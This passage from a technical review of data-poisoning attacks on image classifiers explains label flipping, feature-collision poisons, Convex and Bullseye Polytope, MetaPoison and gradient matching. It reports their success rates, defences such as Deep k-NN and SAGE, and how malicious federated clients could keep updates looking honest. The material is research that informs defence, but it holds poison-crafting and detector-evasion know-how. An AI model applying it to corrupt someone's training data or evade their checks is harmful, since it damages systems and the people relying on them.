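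The first three columns of figures in the next table come from their experiments. The last two estimate the measure that Sun and colleagues used by adding the original mistakes to the lost recall. This assumes that the model assigns every newly misclassified image to the target class.

| Pair | Mistaken for target, no attack | Recall lost, 10% malicious (points) | Recall lost, 30% malicious (points) | Assigned to target, 10% malicious | Assigned to target, 30% malicious |
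|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 1.6% | 6.3 | 48.3 | 7.9% | 49.9% |
| Car to truck | 5.6% | 6.2 | 36.3 | 11.8% | 41.9% |
| Dog to cat | 20.0% | 6.1 | 49.5 | 26.1% | 69.5% |
| Trousers to dress | 1.8% | 2.2 | 40.3 | 4.0% | 42.1% |
| Coat to shirt | 5.1% | 10.0 | 28.7 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 11.8% | 8.9 | 19.9 | 20.7% | 31.7% |

At 10%, the three CIFAR-10 pairs lost nearly the same amount of recall. Elsewhere the paper reports losses of 10.2, 6.0 and 7.9 points for the same setting, so the results vary more between sets of runs than between pairs. They are weak evidence that airplane to bird is easier, and no evidence that dog to cat is.

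Recall for dogs also started lower. At 40%, it had fallen by 69.2 points to zero, while recall for airplanes had fallen by 73 points and the model still recognised some of them. By this measure the airplane attack was more effective, although the dog attack could not have lowered recall any further.

The estimates in the last two columns give a different ranking. At 10%, the order in both datasets matches that of the original mistakes, with dog to cat far ahead on CIFAR-10. At 30%, dog to cat is still first, but the order on Fashion-MNIST is reversed. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of measure. An attacker benefits from every dog the model classifies as a cat, whatever the cause, but the attack is responsible only for the lost recall.

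Perifanis and Pavlidis report the background rate, which is how often the model makes the mistake the attacker wants without an attack. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of test image and wrong class because the clean model already made the mistake the attacker wanted.

### Whether confusion and distance measure the same thing

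Tolpegin and colleagues counted mistakes, not distances, so their finding contradicts Sun and colleagues only if mistakes and distances are correlated. They often should be, but there are several reasons they might not be.

The distance between the averages of two classes is the same in both directions, so it can't show which class a model more often mistakes for the other. For example, a model can mistake many shirts for T-shirts but few T-shirts for shirts. *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) had to make its table of mistakes symmetric before using it as distances between classes.

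The distance between averages also doesn't account for how widely each class is spread. Suppose the boundary lies halfway between two classes that follow a normal distribution along the line joining their averages. If the averages are 4 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 2, the model misclassifies 16% of each class. If the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, it misclassifies 2%. ADA would choose the second pair because its averages are closer, although the model confuses the first pair about seven times as often.

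Long training can make the distance between classes uninformative for choosing a target. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that, late in training, the features of each class's examples gather around their average, and the class averages move towards equal lengths and equal angles from one another. If the collapse were complete, all the averages would be the same distance apart, so no target class would be closer to the source class than any other.

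Complete collapse is rare in practice. According to *MahaVar* (2026), it requires training long after the model stops making mistakes on its training data, although the trend toward collapse appears earlier. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) found that the distances between classes keep some finer structure that collapse doesn't predict. The small network that Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was probably far from collapse, but a large network trained for a long time on little data could be close to it.

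Xu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They studied attacks on single test images in centralised training, where the attacker alters a small part of the training data but leaves the labels correct. They measured how consistently clean models classified an image correctly during training, and how large a single gradient step had to be to make a clean model give the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The second measure loosely resembles attacking distance. Both predicted how often attacks succeeded, but the gradient step still separated easier targets from harder ones among images that the models classified about equally consistently, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

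For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all but cats and horses, the wrong class that was easiest to induce needed a smaller average step than the hardest one. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between images.

Another of their results casts doubt on the gradient estimate in ADA, which uses only the current model's probabilities. In attacks that tried to make models classify airplanes as birds, the finished model's confidence poorly predicted which attacks would succeed. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on images that models had classified correctly throughout training and 91% of the time on images classified less consistently, although the finished model was almost certain about both groups.

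### How the experiments differ

The two federated studies also made different comparisons. Sun and colleagues kept the source class fixed and looked for the best target. Tolpegin and colleagues compared pairs with different source classes, such as airplane to bird and dog to cat. They didn't test dog to truck, so their results can't show whether cat or truck is the better target for dogs. Airplanes may lose more recall than dogs for reasons unrelated to the target, for example because the model classifies more of them correctly to begin with.

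The studies also differ in timing. Sun and colleagues attacked a model that had already converged and used the best result from the next 50 rounds, so an attack could score well by changing the model's answer only briefly. When Tolpegin and colleagues compared pairs, they had malicious clients take part throughout training and measured the effect at the end. By then the rule for f should matter more than distance. Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment fits this explanation, since relabelling a fifth of the circles had no effect even though circles and donuts look very similar.

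An attacker can also choose classes by rarity instead of similarity. Xie and colleagues describe an "edge-case" attack that flips labels into classes with few examples. The attack worked best when the attacker held most of those examples. When honest clients held more of them, their updates erased its effect. Both results agree with the rule for f.

These differences could explain the whole conflict, but no published result confirms this. A direct test would relabel dogs as each of the nine other classes in turn, and compare the recall lost with both the distance and the number of mistakes before the attack. Sun and colleagues tried different target classes for each source class but published only the average, and *Partner in Crime* tested every pair but reports mainly the median and best cases. The individual results from either study would greatly help to settle the question.

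## How feature collision works

Feature collision comes from research on central training, where one party collects all the data and trains the model. An attacker may only be able to put images on the web and wait for someone to collect them. Other people then choose the labels, so a picture of a cat gets the label "cat". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that such an attacker can still make the model commit a specific error of the attacker's choice. A poisoned image can look like a cat and be correctly labeled, but a model trained on it misclassifies one particular photograph of a dog.

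### The objective

The attacker starts with two images. The victim image v, here a dog, is the photograph the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The base image b is an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the attacker alters to make the poison. The paper calls v the "target instance" and b the "base instance". Its "target class" is the true class of v, which is called the source class in label flipping. The attacker never changes v, and the model never trains on it.

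The poison is the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(v)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the feature vectors of the poison and the victim image. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of the poison and the base image, weighted by β. If β is small, the poison may look odd, but raising β to make it look like a normal cat also moves its features further from the dog's.

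Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the extractor adds up their values to get a single feature, and the victim image's feature is 10 higher than the base image's. If β is 0, the best poison raises every pixel by 0.1 and closes the gap completely. If β is 100, it raises every pixel by 0.05 and leaves a gap of 5. With 10,000 pixels, raising each by only 0.001 would close the whole gap. Many tiny changes add up to a large change in a feature, which is why a poison can look like one animal and have the features of another.

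### Two alternating steps

A real feature extractor is too complicated for a formula to give the best poison directly. Shafahi and colleagues begin with the base image and repeat two steps, where λ is the step size:

1. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that brings the feature vector closer to the victim image's: x̂ = x − λ · ∇‖φ(x) − φ(v)‖².
2. Move every pixel part of the way back to the base image: x = (x̂ + λβ · b) / (1 + λβ).

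Suppose λβ is 0.25 and a pixel has the value 100 in the base image. If the first step raises it to 110, the second brings it back down to (110 + 25) / 1.25 = 108. A larger β would bring it closer to 100.

In the first experiment, the procedure stopped after a fixed number of repetitions, or once the two feature vectors were closer together than those of any two training images.

### Why retraining moves the boundary

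In a common form of transfer learning, developers freeze a feature extractor that someone else has trained and train only a new output layer for their own task. The output layer receives only feature vectors, so a poison with nearly the same features as the victim image produces nearly the same output-layer gradient as the victim image would with the false label "cat". In this setting, feature collision has nearly the same effect as relabelling the victim image, but the data contains no false labels.

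In the earlier example with two features, the model predicts "dog" whenever the first feature is larger than the second. Suppose the victim image has features (2, 1) and the poison has features (1.95, 1). Both are on the dog side, but the poison is labeled "cat", so it has a high loss and training moves the boundary. If the boundary tilts by about 21 degrees, the model predicts "dog" only when the first feature is more than 2.2 times the second. The poison and the victim image are then both on the cat side, while a more typical dog at (3, 0.5) is still on the dog side.

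The victim image now falls on the poison's side of the new boundary because it is closer to the poison (0.05) than the poison is to the boundary (about 0.10). *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) gives this as the condition for success, provided that the model learns to classify the poison according to its label.

### One poison and a frozen extractor

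Shafahi and colleagues first attacked InceptionV3, a large public image classifier, with every layer frozen except the last. They trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 photographs of each. Then, for each of 1,099 test photographs in turn, they made one poison with that photograph as the victim image, added the poison to the training data and retrained the last layer from random weights.

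The attack succeeded all 1,099 times. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The attack also succeeded every time when each pixel could change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and on all 100 victim images tested with cats as a third class.

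The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. In two dimensions, a boundary rotated that far would misclassify many other photographs, but InceptionV3's feature vectors have 2,048 entries, so the boundary can probably tilt in directions along which the other photographs hardly differ.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% isn't typical. The output layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example perfectly, including the poison. Because the layer can separate the poison from every genuine dog in the training data, the rule for f gives a value of effectively 100% at the poison's position in latent space, as it does for images with a backdoor trigger.

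### Retraining the whole network

The second experiment used CIFAR-10 and a small version of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Shafahi and colleagues took a network already trained on clean data and trained all its layers for ten more passes over data that included the poison.

With a frozen feature extractor, training can change only the decision boundary. When the extractor was trained too, a single poison failed. Before this extra training, a poisoned frog image had nearly the same features as the victim image, an airplane. Afterwards, the frog was back among the frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary had hardly moved. The poison depends on small pixel patterns that the extractor responds to wrongly, and training on the poison with its correct label corrects that response. The victim image doesn't contain those patterns, so its features stay where they were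 and the collision disappears.

To keep the features of the poison and victim images close together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the victim image into each base image before altering it. At 30% opacity, a pixel that is 100 in the base image and 200 in the victim image becomes 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. They also used 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To separate the victim image from the poisons, the network would have to learn features that distinguish it from 50 varied pictures that each contain a faint copy of it.

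With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training data, the model classified a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% for random victim images and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the clean model had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The decision boundary again hardly moved, but this time training pulled the victim image's features into the class of the poisons.

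In a test on one victim image, the attack failed without the overlay, without the optimisation, or when all the poisons were made from the same base image. Needing the overlay makes this experiment weaker evidence for feature collision than the first one, because the poisons contain visible parts of the victim image as well as its features.

### Surrounding the victim image

Both experiments assume that the attacker has the exact feature extractor. Shafahi and colleagues consider this reasonable because many developers use well-known public networks. An attacker who does not know the extractor has to make the poison on substitute models and hope that the features also match in the real one.

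Zhu and colleagues explain why poisons made using one network often fail against another. Each network has its own latent space, so a poison that collides with the victim image in one may be some distance from it in another. Requiring a collision in several substitute models at once makes the problem harder, since every entry of every feature vector has to match. The optimisation then tends to add visible traces of the victim image to the poison. In one example, the outline of a fish appeared in pictures of hooks.

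Their attack, Convex Polytope, drops the demand that any poison match the victim image. It makes k poisons p₁ to pₖ whose feature vectors surround the victim image's, by minimising

‖φ(v) − Σⱼ cⱼ · φ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φ(v)‖²

summed over the substitute models. The weights cⱼ can't be negative and must add up to one, and each model has its own set of them. A fixed limit on the change to each pixel replaces the β term.

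This works because the output layer is a linear classifier, so its cat score minus its dog score changes linearly across the latent space. Suppose one poison has the features (1, 2) and another (3, 0), so that the victim image at (2, 1) is halfway between them. The score difference at the victim image is then the average of the differences at the two poisons. If the output layer classifies both poisons as cats, both differences are positive, so their average is too, and the victim image is also classified as a cat. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of poisons that enclose the victim image. They also prove that if the victim image is outside the region the poisons enclose, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "cat" and the victim image something else.

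The main test used five altered ship images to try to make a model classify a chosen frog image as a ship. The researchers made the poisons on 18 substitute models and tried them on eight other networks, two of which had designs that no substitute shared. They trained only the output layer of each network, on 500 images. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any network, while Convex Polytope reached or came close to a 50% success rate on most of them. When the researchers retrained all the layers, surrounding the victim image in the last latent space almost never worked. Surrounding it in several layers succeeded more than 60% of the time on networks whose design was among the substitutes, but did poorly on GoogLeNet, whose design was very different.

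*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identifies a weakness in this objective. The objective reaches its minimum as soon as the victim image is inside the enclosed region, even just inside the edge. Suppose two poisons are at 0 and 10 on a line and the victim image is at 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy the objective perfectly, but if the victim image is 2 units further left in the real network, it falls outside the region.

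Bullseye Polytope fixes every weight at 1/k, so the objective becomes

‖φ(v) − (1/k) · Σⱼ φ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φ(v)‖²

and the victim image has to match the average of the poisons. In the example, the poisons might move to −4 and 6, which leaves a margin of 5 on each side. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the calculation. For five poisons, the time fell from 1,002 minutes to 47.

A version of Bullseye Polytope that averaged over several random variations of each substitute model raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points over Convex Polytope when networks trained only the output layer, and by about 27 points when they retrained every layer. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. More equal weights generally worked better, so the gain comes from centring the victim image. However, when the substitute models had trained on entirely different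 images from the real network, both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25% of the time, and Bullseye Polytope had hardly any advantage.

In most failed attacks, the training data contained genuine frog images so close to the victim image that the model classified it as a frog. Increasing the number of poisons from three to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 58%, probably because the poisons then outnumbered the nearby frogs. The rule for f describes this same competition, although here every label in the data is correct.

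### Poisoning without a collision

Colliding features are only a means to an end, since the attacker really wants the model to give the wrong answer after training. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, optimise for that directly. If θ(P) stands for the parameters that result from training on data with the poisons P, their method looks for the P that minimises

loss(v, "cat"; θ(P))

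Solving this exactly would take a complete training run for every small change to a poison. MetaPoison instead trains a copy of a model for only two steps on the poisoned data, measures the loss for the victim image with the wrong label, and calculates how each pixel of the poisons affected that loss. It does this for 24 models at different stages of training, so that the poisons work whenever the real model trains on them.

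In the setting of the second *Poison Frogs* experiment, 25 poisons were enough for MetaPoison to succeed every time, without any overlay. It also worked on networks trained from scratch, starting from random values. With 1% of the training data poisoned, one common network design classified a chosen bird image as a dog 72% of the time. Feature collision never succeeded in that test, unsurprisingly, because an untrained network has no useful latent space in which poisons can collide with the target.

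Plots of the latent space show that MetaPoison's poisons don't overlap with the victim image and aren't among the other images of its class. Yet after training, the victim image is on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A clean-label attack therefore doesn't need a collision, and a defence that looks only for collisions could miss MetaPoison.

### How fragile the attacks are

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated the published attacks and then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials each. For feature collision, they used the version with full retraining, 50 poisons and the overlay. It succeeded 92% of the time, more often than in the original paper, possibly because they retrained for 20 passes instead of ten. For Convex Polytope, they trained only the network's output layer, so the results for the two attacks aren't directly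 comparable.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Standard training method, with randomly cropped and mirrored images | 51% | 12% or 19% |
| ResNet18 as the attacked network | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| No pixel changed by more than 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor first trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
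| Victim image mirrored after the attack | 7% | 40% |

The paper gives two different figures for Convex Polytope under standard training. Feature collision fell below 20% in five of the six variations, most of which are conditions a real attacker would face.

The limit on pixel changes also affects whether the attack counts as "clean-label". Without a limit, feature collision made one image of a cat unrecognisable. But people don't reliably spot subtler poisons. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons with altered images and correct labels.

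A poison made for one photograph of a dog does little to change how the model classifies another photograph of the same dog. Aghakhani and colleagues partly overcame this by centring the poisons on the average features of several photographs of one car. Using five photographs instead of one raised success on unseen angles by 16 percentage points, to about 50%. Adding a trigger also broadens the attack. In *DRL-CLBA* (2026), an attack on speech classifiers, the poisons collide with recordings that contain a trigger sound, which makes the attack a backdoor. Unlike label flipping, neither method makes a model misclassify ordinary dogs in general.

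Schwarzschild and colleagues also set up a common test for all the attacks. For CIFAR-10, they allowed 25 poisons among 2,500 images when the network trained only its output layer, and 500 among 50,000 when it trained from scratch. No pixel could change by more than 8 out of 255. Witches' Brew makes poisons whose gradients point in the direction the attacker wants the model to move, instead of relying on collisions.

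| Attack | Frozen extractor, known | Frozen extractor, unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Even the figures for an unknown extractor may overstate the attacks' effect. Without any poison, the two networks in that test misclassified about 23% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the attacker's class would get about 2.5% of images anyway.

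The 22% success rate for a known extractor is far below the 100% in the experiment with dogs and fish, even though the pixel limit here was looser. One likely reason is image size. A CIFAR-10 image has only about 3,000 pixel values, so each has to change more to move the features as far. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that larger base images needed fewer steps. Feature collision also did better, at 49%, on the somewhat larger images of TinyImageNet, though that test used a different network and ten times as many poisons.

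Results against unknown extractors depend heavily on the attacker's resources. The common test gave the attacker one substitute model, while Zhu and colleagues used 18 and allowed pixel changes three times as large. When Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker use several models and 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 69% of the time against an unknown network, and Convex Polytope only 37%. Plain collisions can therefore transfer. But each class in the dataset had only 250 images, and when the researchers searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, no single website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results.

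Training from scratch doesn't fully protect a model either. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, Witches' Brew in 32%, and plain feature collision in 4%. With so few trials, the difference between the first two could be chance.

### Finding the poisons in the training data

Checking labels doesn't help against these attacks because the labels are correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) therefore recommends examining the network's internal features. Collisions are fairly easy to detect this way because the features of an image labelled "cat" lie among those of dog images.

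*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a simple rule. For each training image, the defence finds the k images with the closest feature vectors. If the training image's label isn't the most common one among those k images, the defence discards it before training.

Suppose there are five poisons and k is 10. At most four of a poison's ten neighbours can be other poisons, so at least six are genuine images. Nearly all of those will be dogs, so the defence discards the poison. In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisons, but the defender doesn't know that number. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to one to two times the number of images per class, because with a much larger k the defence starts to discard genuine images too.

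| Attack | Poisons removed | Good images removed | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Convex Polytope | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 0% |

These figures cover only sets of poisons that had worked without a defence. Removing the images furthest from the average of their class was about as effective against Convex Polytope, but caught only half of the feature collision poisons.

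Han and colleagues recently retested the defence and got very different counts. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons per attack, it found on average only 34 to 115 of the feature collision poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 15–35% to 0–10%. For Bullseye Polytope, the defence found fewer than half of the poisons, and success fell from at least 95% to at most 20%. Each setting had 20 trials, so a single success changes the rate by 5 percentage points. This makes the feature collision results rough, but the drop for Bullseye Polytope is far too large to be chance.

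The likely explanation is that Han and colleagues limited the pixel changes, so many poisons never got close to the victim image. These poisons stay among images of their own class, so the defence keeps them, but they do little harm there. The defence catches the dangerous poisons, which are the ones that do get close. It also found more poisons when Han and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes, which fits this explanation.

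The neighbour vote fails if poisons outnumber the genuine images around the victim image. This can happen when the victim image's class is rare or absent from the training data. For rare classes, Peri and colleagues suggest duplicating the images until all classes are the same size. They also acknowledge that the defence depends on poisons clustering near another class, which MetaPoison's poisons don't do.

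Han and colleagues propose SAGE, a method that compares each training image with a small set of images that an expert has checked. With two clean images per class and two confirmed poisons, SAGE found at least 96% of the poisons on average in every CIFAR-10 test of feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching (the method behind Witches' Brew). It removed at most 2% of the training data. The two confirmed poisons are hard to obtain because professional inspectors often miss them. SAGE and Deep k-NN also require access to the training images, which the party that trains the model has in central training.

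## What feature collision hides in a federated update

Deep k-NN finds colliding images by examining the training data, but a federated server receives only an update. Collision can therefore hide an attack from the server only by making that update look more like an honest one. Collision doesn't do this at the output layer, where a picture of a cat with a dog's features produces the same gradient as a picture of a dog relabelled "cat".

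### The gradient of a colliding example

In the earlier two-feature model, the output weights were (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for cat, and the photograph of a dog had the feature vector (2, 1). Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until its feature vector is also (2, 1), and keeps the correct label "cat". The output-layer gradient depends only on the feature vector, the label and the current weights, so the altered picture gives the same gradient as the photograph of the dog relabeled "cat": +0.731 · (2, 1) on the dog weights and −0.731 · (2, 1) on the cat weights.

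The table compares this with an honest cat at (1, 2) and with a cat altered only halfway. The dog photograph starts with a dog score 1 point above its cat score, and the last column shows how much one training step of size 0.1 reduces that lead.

| Example labelled "cat" | Feature vector | Cosine with the honest cat's gradient | Length of gradient | Dog's lead removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cat | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
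| Cat altered halfway | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| Cat altered to collide | (2, 1) | 0.80 | 2.31 | 0.73 |
| Dog with a false label | (2, 1) | 0.80 | 2.31 | 0.73 |

Feature collision makes the cat picture's gradient 2.7 times as long and less like that of an ordinary cat picture. The same change gives the attack its strength. The closer the picture's features are to the dog's, the more the weights have to change before the model classifies it as a cat, and the more that change affects how the model classifies the dog. So at the output layer, the attacker can't get the full effect of a collision while keeping the gradient of an ordinary cat picture.

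The cosine of 0.80 is fairly high only because dogs and cats lie close together in this latent space. With two classes, the gradients of two examples with the same label have the same cosine as their feature vectors, and the cosine between (2, 1) and (1, 2) is 0.80. The gradient of a relabelled dog therefore also has a cosine of 0.80 with that of an honest cat. The gradients of the relabelled dog and the altered cat both have a cosine of −1 with that of an honest dog at (2, 1).

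For classes that are further apart, the resemblance disappears. In the earlier example with three classes, trucks averaged (−1, 0). If the attacker alters a truck to collide with the dog and keeps the label "truck", its gradient on the truck weights has a cosine of −0.89 with that of an average truck. (In many networks the features can't be negative, and then this cosine can't fall below zero.)

The totals for a whole client also match. Suppose a client holds 100 dogs and 100 cats, and the model classifies all of them correctly and confidently. If the client relabels its dogs as cats, the model predicts 100 dogs and the client has no "dog" labels, so the gradient on b_dog is +100. If it instead alters all its cats to collide with dogs, the model predicts 200 dogs and the client has 100 "dog" labels, which again gives +100. In the second case, the labels are all correct, but the server can't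 count labels separately from predictions.

Collision is less effective than relabelling at confusing a whole class, because the malicious clients' real dogs keep their correct labels. If a share m of equally large clients relabel their dogs, f is m. If they alter the same number of cats instead, f is only m / (1 + m). With 40% malicious clients, f is 29%, and even if every client is malicious, it can't exceed one half.

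### Earlier layers

Below the output layer, the two gradients differ. The gradient on the feature vector is still the same for both pictures, since it depends only on the coefficients and the output weights. Here it is g = (0.731, −0.731). The gradient on the extractor's own parameters is

J(x)ᵀ · g

where J(x) is a table of how much each feature of the image x changes when each parameter changes. This table depends on the pixels, and the two pictures have different pixels.

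Suppose an image has three pixels, and the extractor is a single layer whose first feature is the sum of the first and third pixels and whose second feature is the second pixel. A dog with pixels (2, 1, 0) and an altered cat with pixels (0, 1, 2) both have the features (2, 1). The gradient on each weight in the extractor is the matching entry of g multiplied by a pixel. The cosine between the two pictures' extractor gradients is therefore the cosine between their pixels, only 0.2, although their output-layer gradients are identical.

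This difference could help the attacker a little. An altered cat has nearly the same pixels as a real cat, so its gradient in the first layers should resemble that of a real cat that the model misclassifies. In a deep network, the resemblance probably fades towards the output, as the picture's internal representation becomes more like a dog's. But this means collision mainly improves the disguise in the first layers, where an ordinary label flip is already hardest to detect. Jebreel and colleagues' detectors examine the output layer because flips are easier to see there.

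The same difference weakens the attack when the extractor trains too. In the three-pixel example, one step of size 0.1 on the extractor's weights moves the altered cat's features from (2, 1) to (1.63, 1.37), towards the cats. It moves the dog's features only a fifth as far, to (1.93, 1.07), so the two images' features no longer match. Shafahi and colleagues saw this on a larger scale when a single poison image returned to its own class during training and the victim image stayed where it was. If the client had relabelled the photograph of the dog instead, the step would have moved the dog's features the full distance.

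### One image among thousands

A collision attack is also hard to notice because it usually aims at one victim image and uses few poisons. Each poison adds at most 1 to the client's gradient on b_dog. If 200 of a client's images are ambiguous, with a p_dog of 0.2 or 0.8, and the model's probabilities are accurate, chance alone gives this gradient a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.16) ≈ 5.7. The effect of one poison is too small to distinguish from that variation, whereas relabelling 100 dogs moves the gradient by more than 17 standard deviations.

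However, a client that relabels a single photograph of a dog also adds at most 1. The attack is hard to see because it changes so few examples, which has nothing to do with collision. Comparing one colliding image with a client that flips a whole class would therefore attribute concealment to collision when it comes from the attack's smaller size.

### Two meanings of "latent space"

The claim that collision hides an attack "in latent space" can refer to two different spaces. One is the space of feature vectors, where each point represents an image and collision places a cat image among dog images. The server can't check these points because computing them requires the images. The other is the space some detectors create by compressing each client's whole update into a few numbers, for example with PCA. Each point there represents a client, and an attack is hidden if the malicious client's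 point lies among those of honest clients.

Disguising poisoned images doesn't necessarily disguise the update they produce. A client that trains on 100 cat images altered to have dog-like features shifts the output layer much as a client that trains on 100 dog images relabelled as cats does, so a detector that separates the second client from the honest ones should usually separate the first. An attacker could also flip labels without altering any images and still send an update that falls among the honest ones.

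To do that, the attacker has to put a constraint on the update itself. In general terms, its client minimises

loss on the attacker's goal + ρ · distance between its update and a typical honest one

where ρ sets how much the second term counts. A larger ρ makes the update more ordinary but usually weakens the attack. Normal client software has no such term, so the attacker has to change how the client trains, which goes beyond poisoning its data. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, report that updates kept inside the region a defence trusts can still damage the global model. That is evidence about constrained updates, and it would hold whether or not any features collided.

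### What a malicious client would gain

Researchers developed clean-label attacks for attackers who can't choose the labels. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who can choose them could simply add the victim image to the training data with the wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues make the same point. A malicious client can choose its labels, so it can add a photograph of a particular dog, label it "cat", and, with no extra work, get the gradient that feature collision is meant to imitate, correct in every layer.

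The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes false labels as generally easier to detect than clean-label poisoning, because the data and labels mismatch more visibly. The server cannot see this mismatch, because it has access to neither the data nor the labels. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) includes clean-label attacks in its study, but notes a common view that model poisoning subsumes data poisoning, since poisoned data matter only by changing some of the updates. On that view, an attacker who fully controls a client has little reason to use feature collision, because it can write the update it wants.

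Sun and colleagues contrast feature collision with their own attack, which relabels the source class as whichever class is nearest in latent space. They write that collision requires altering data and knowing how both classes' data are distributed, while their attack requires neither altering data nor knowing about the target class. They are right about the alteration, but they understate the knowledge their own attack uses and overstate what collision needs. The full-knowledge version of their attack uses examples of every class. To make a poison by feature collision, an attacker needs one victim image, one base image and the feature extractor, but no knowledge of the training data.

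Feature collision helps a malicious client if somebody checks labels before training. In a federation of hospitals, for example, a second doctor might confirm each diagnosis, and a dishonest employee could then alter images but not labels. An altered image with a correct label passes this check if the alteration is subtle enough.

The altered cat wouldn't pass every check at the client. The collision is designed to make the current global model classify it as a dog, and the model does, so software that compares the model's predictions with the labels would flag it just as it flags a relabelled dog. AntiFLipper's accuracy report would also count it as an error, although one or two such errors among thousands of images would hardly change the reported accuracy.

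### Poison in an honest client's data

An outsider gains much more from collision, because someone without access to the labels cannot flip them. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's messages and contributes training data by emailing people inside an organisation. In a federated system, the recipients' devices could then train on those emails. The clients are honest, their software is untouched, and their owners label everything correctly.

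This could also change the updates the server receives. If 50 altered cat pictures reach a single client, they add at most 50 to its gradient on b_dog, which is almost nine standard deviations in the example above. If they reach 50 clients of equal size, one picture each, each client's gradient changes by at most 1. After one training step the average update is the same in both cases, but in the second no client stands out, so detectors that look for a minority of unusual clients would find nothing. The effect on the global model could still be small, because 50 clients might hold thousands of real dog pictures, some of them similar to the victim image.

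The outsider, however, doesn't receive the global model, so it has to make its poisons on a substitute. Such poisons often fail against a different extractor, as tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Schwarzschild and colleagues showed. The outsider is most likely to succeed when the federation starts from a well-known public extractor and keeps it frozen.

### A feature extractor that changes every round

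A malicious client receives the global model in every round it takes part in. In standard tests of feature collision, including the recent ones by Han and colleagues, the attacker is assumed to know the pretrained extractor that the victim will go on to train. A malicious client has the same knowledge and also knows how its own software trains. It can't know the other clients' updates, so a poison made for round t may no longer collide in round t + 1.

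Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that feature collision works only when a pretrained model is trained further, and that it fails once the feature extractor changes. This holds for the single poison tested in the original feature collision paper, but not as an absolute rule, because that paper's attack with 50 poisons and an overlay often survived full retraining.

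The client can make new poisons in each round, but this takes far more computation than relabelling. The original paper's single-poison test on CIFAR-10 used 12,000 optimisation steps, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. A client with 1,000 images does the same amount of computation in 12 passes over its data, whereas Tolpegin and colleagues' clients made only one pass per round. Making fifty new poisons would take as much computation as about 600 passes over the data. A false label doesn't need recalculating, because the photograph of the dog still has the dog's features however the extractor changes.

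Poisons go out of date more slowly late in training, when the global model changes little from round to round, and not at all if the extractor is frozen. The problem is worst for phones in a large federation, where a client may wait thousands of rounds between turns. Its old poisons would be out of date by then, although it could make new ones from the global model it has just received.

### Gradient matching with clean labels

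The published federated experiment closest to collision uses gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*. Geiping and colleagues designed it for networks trained from scratch, where collision performs badly. It works as follows:

1. Take a trained, clean model and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Calculate the gradient that the victim image would produce with the false label.
3. Alter a set of correctly labelled images, within a limit on each pixel, so that the sum of their gradients points in the same direction.

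With v as the dog, x₁ to x_P as the altered cats and gradients taken over all layers, the poisons minimise

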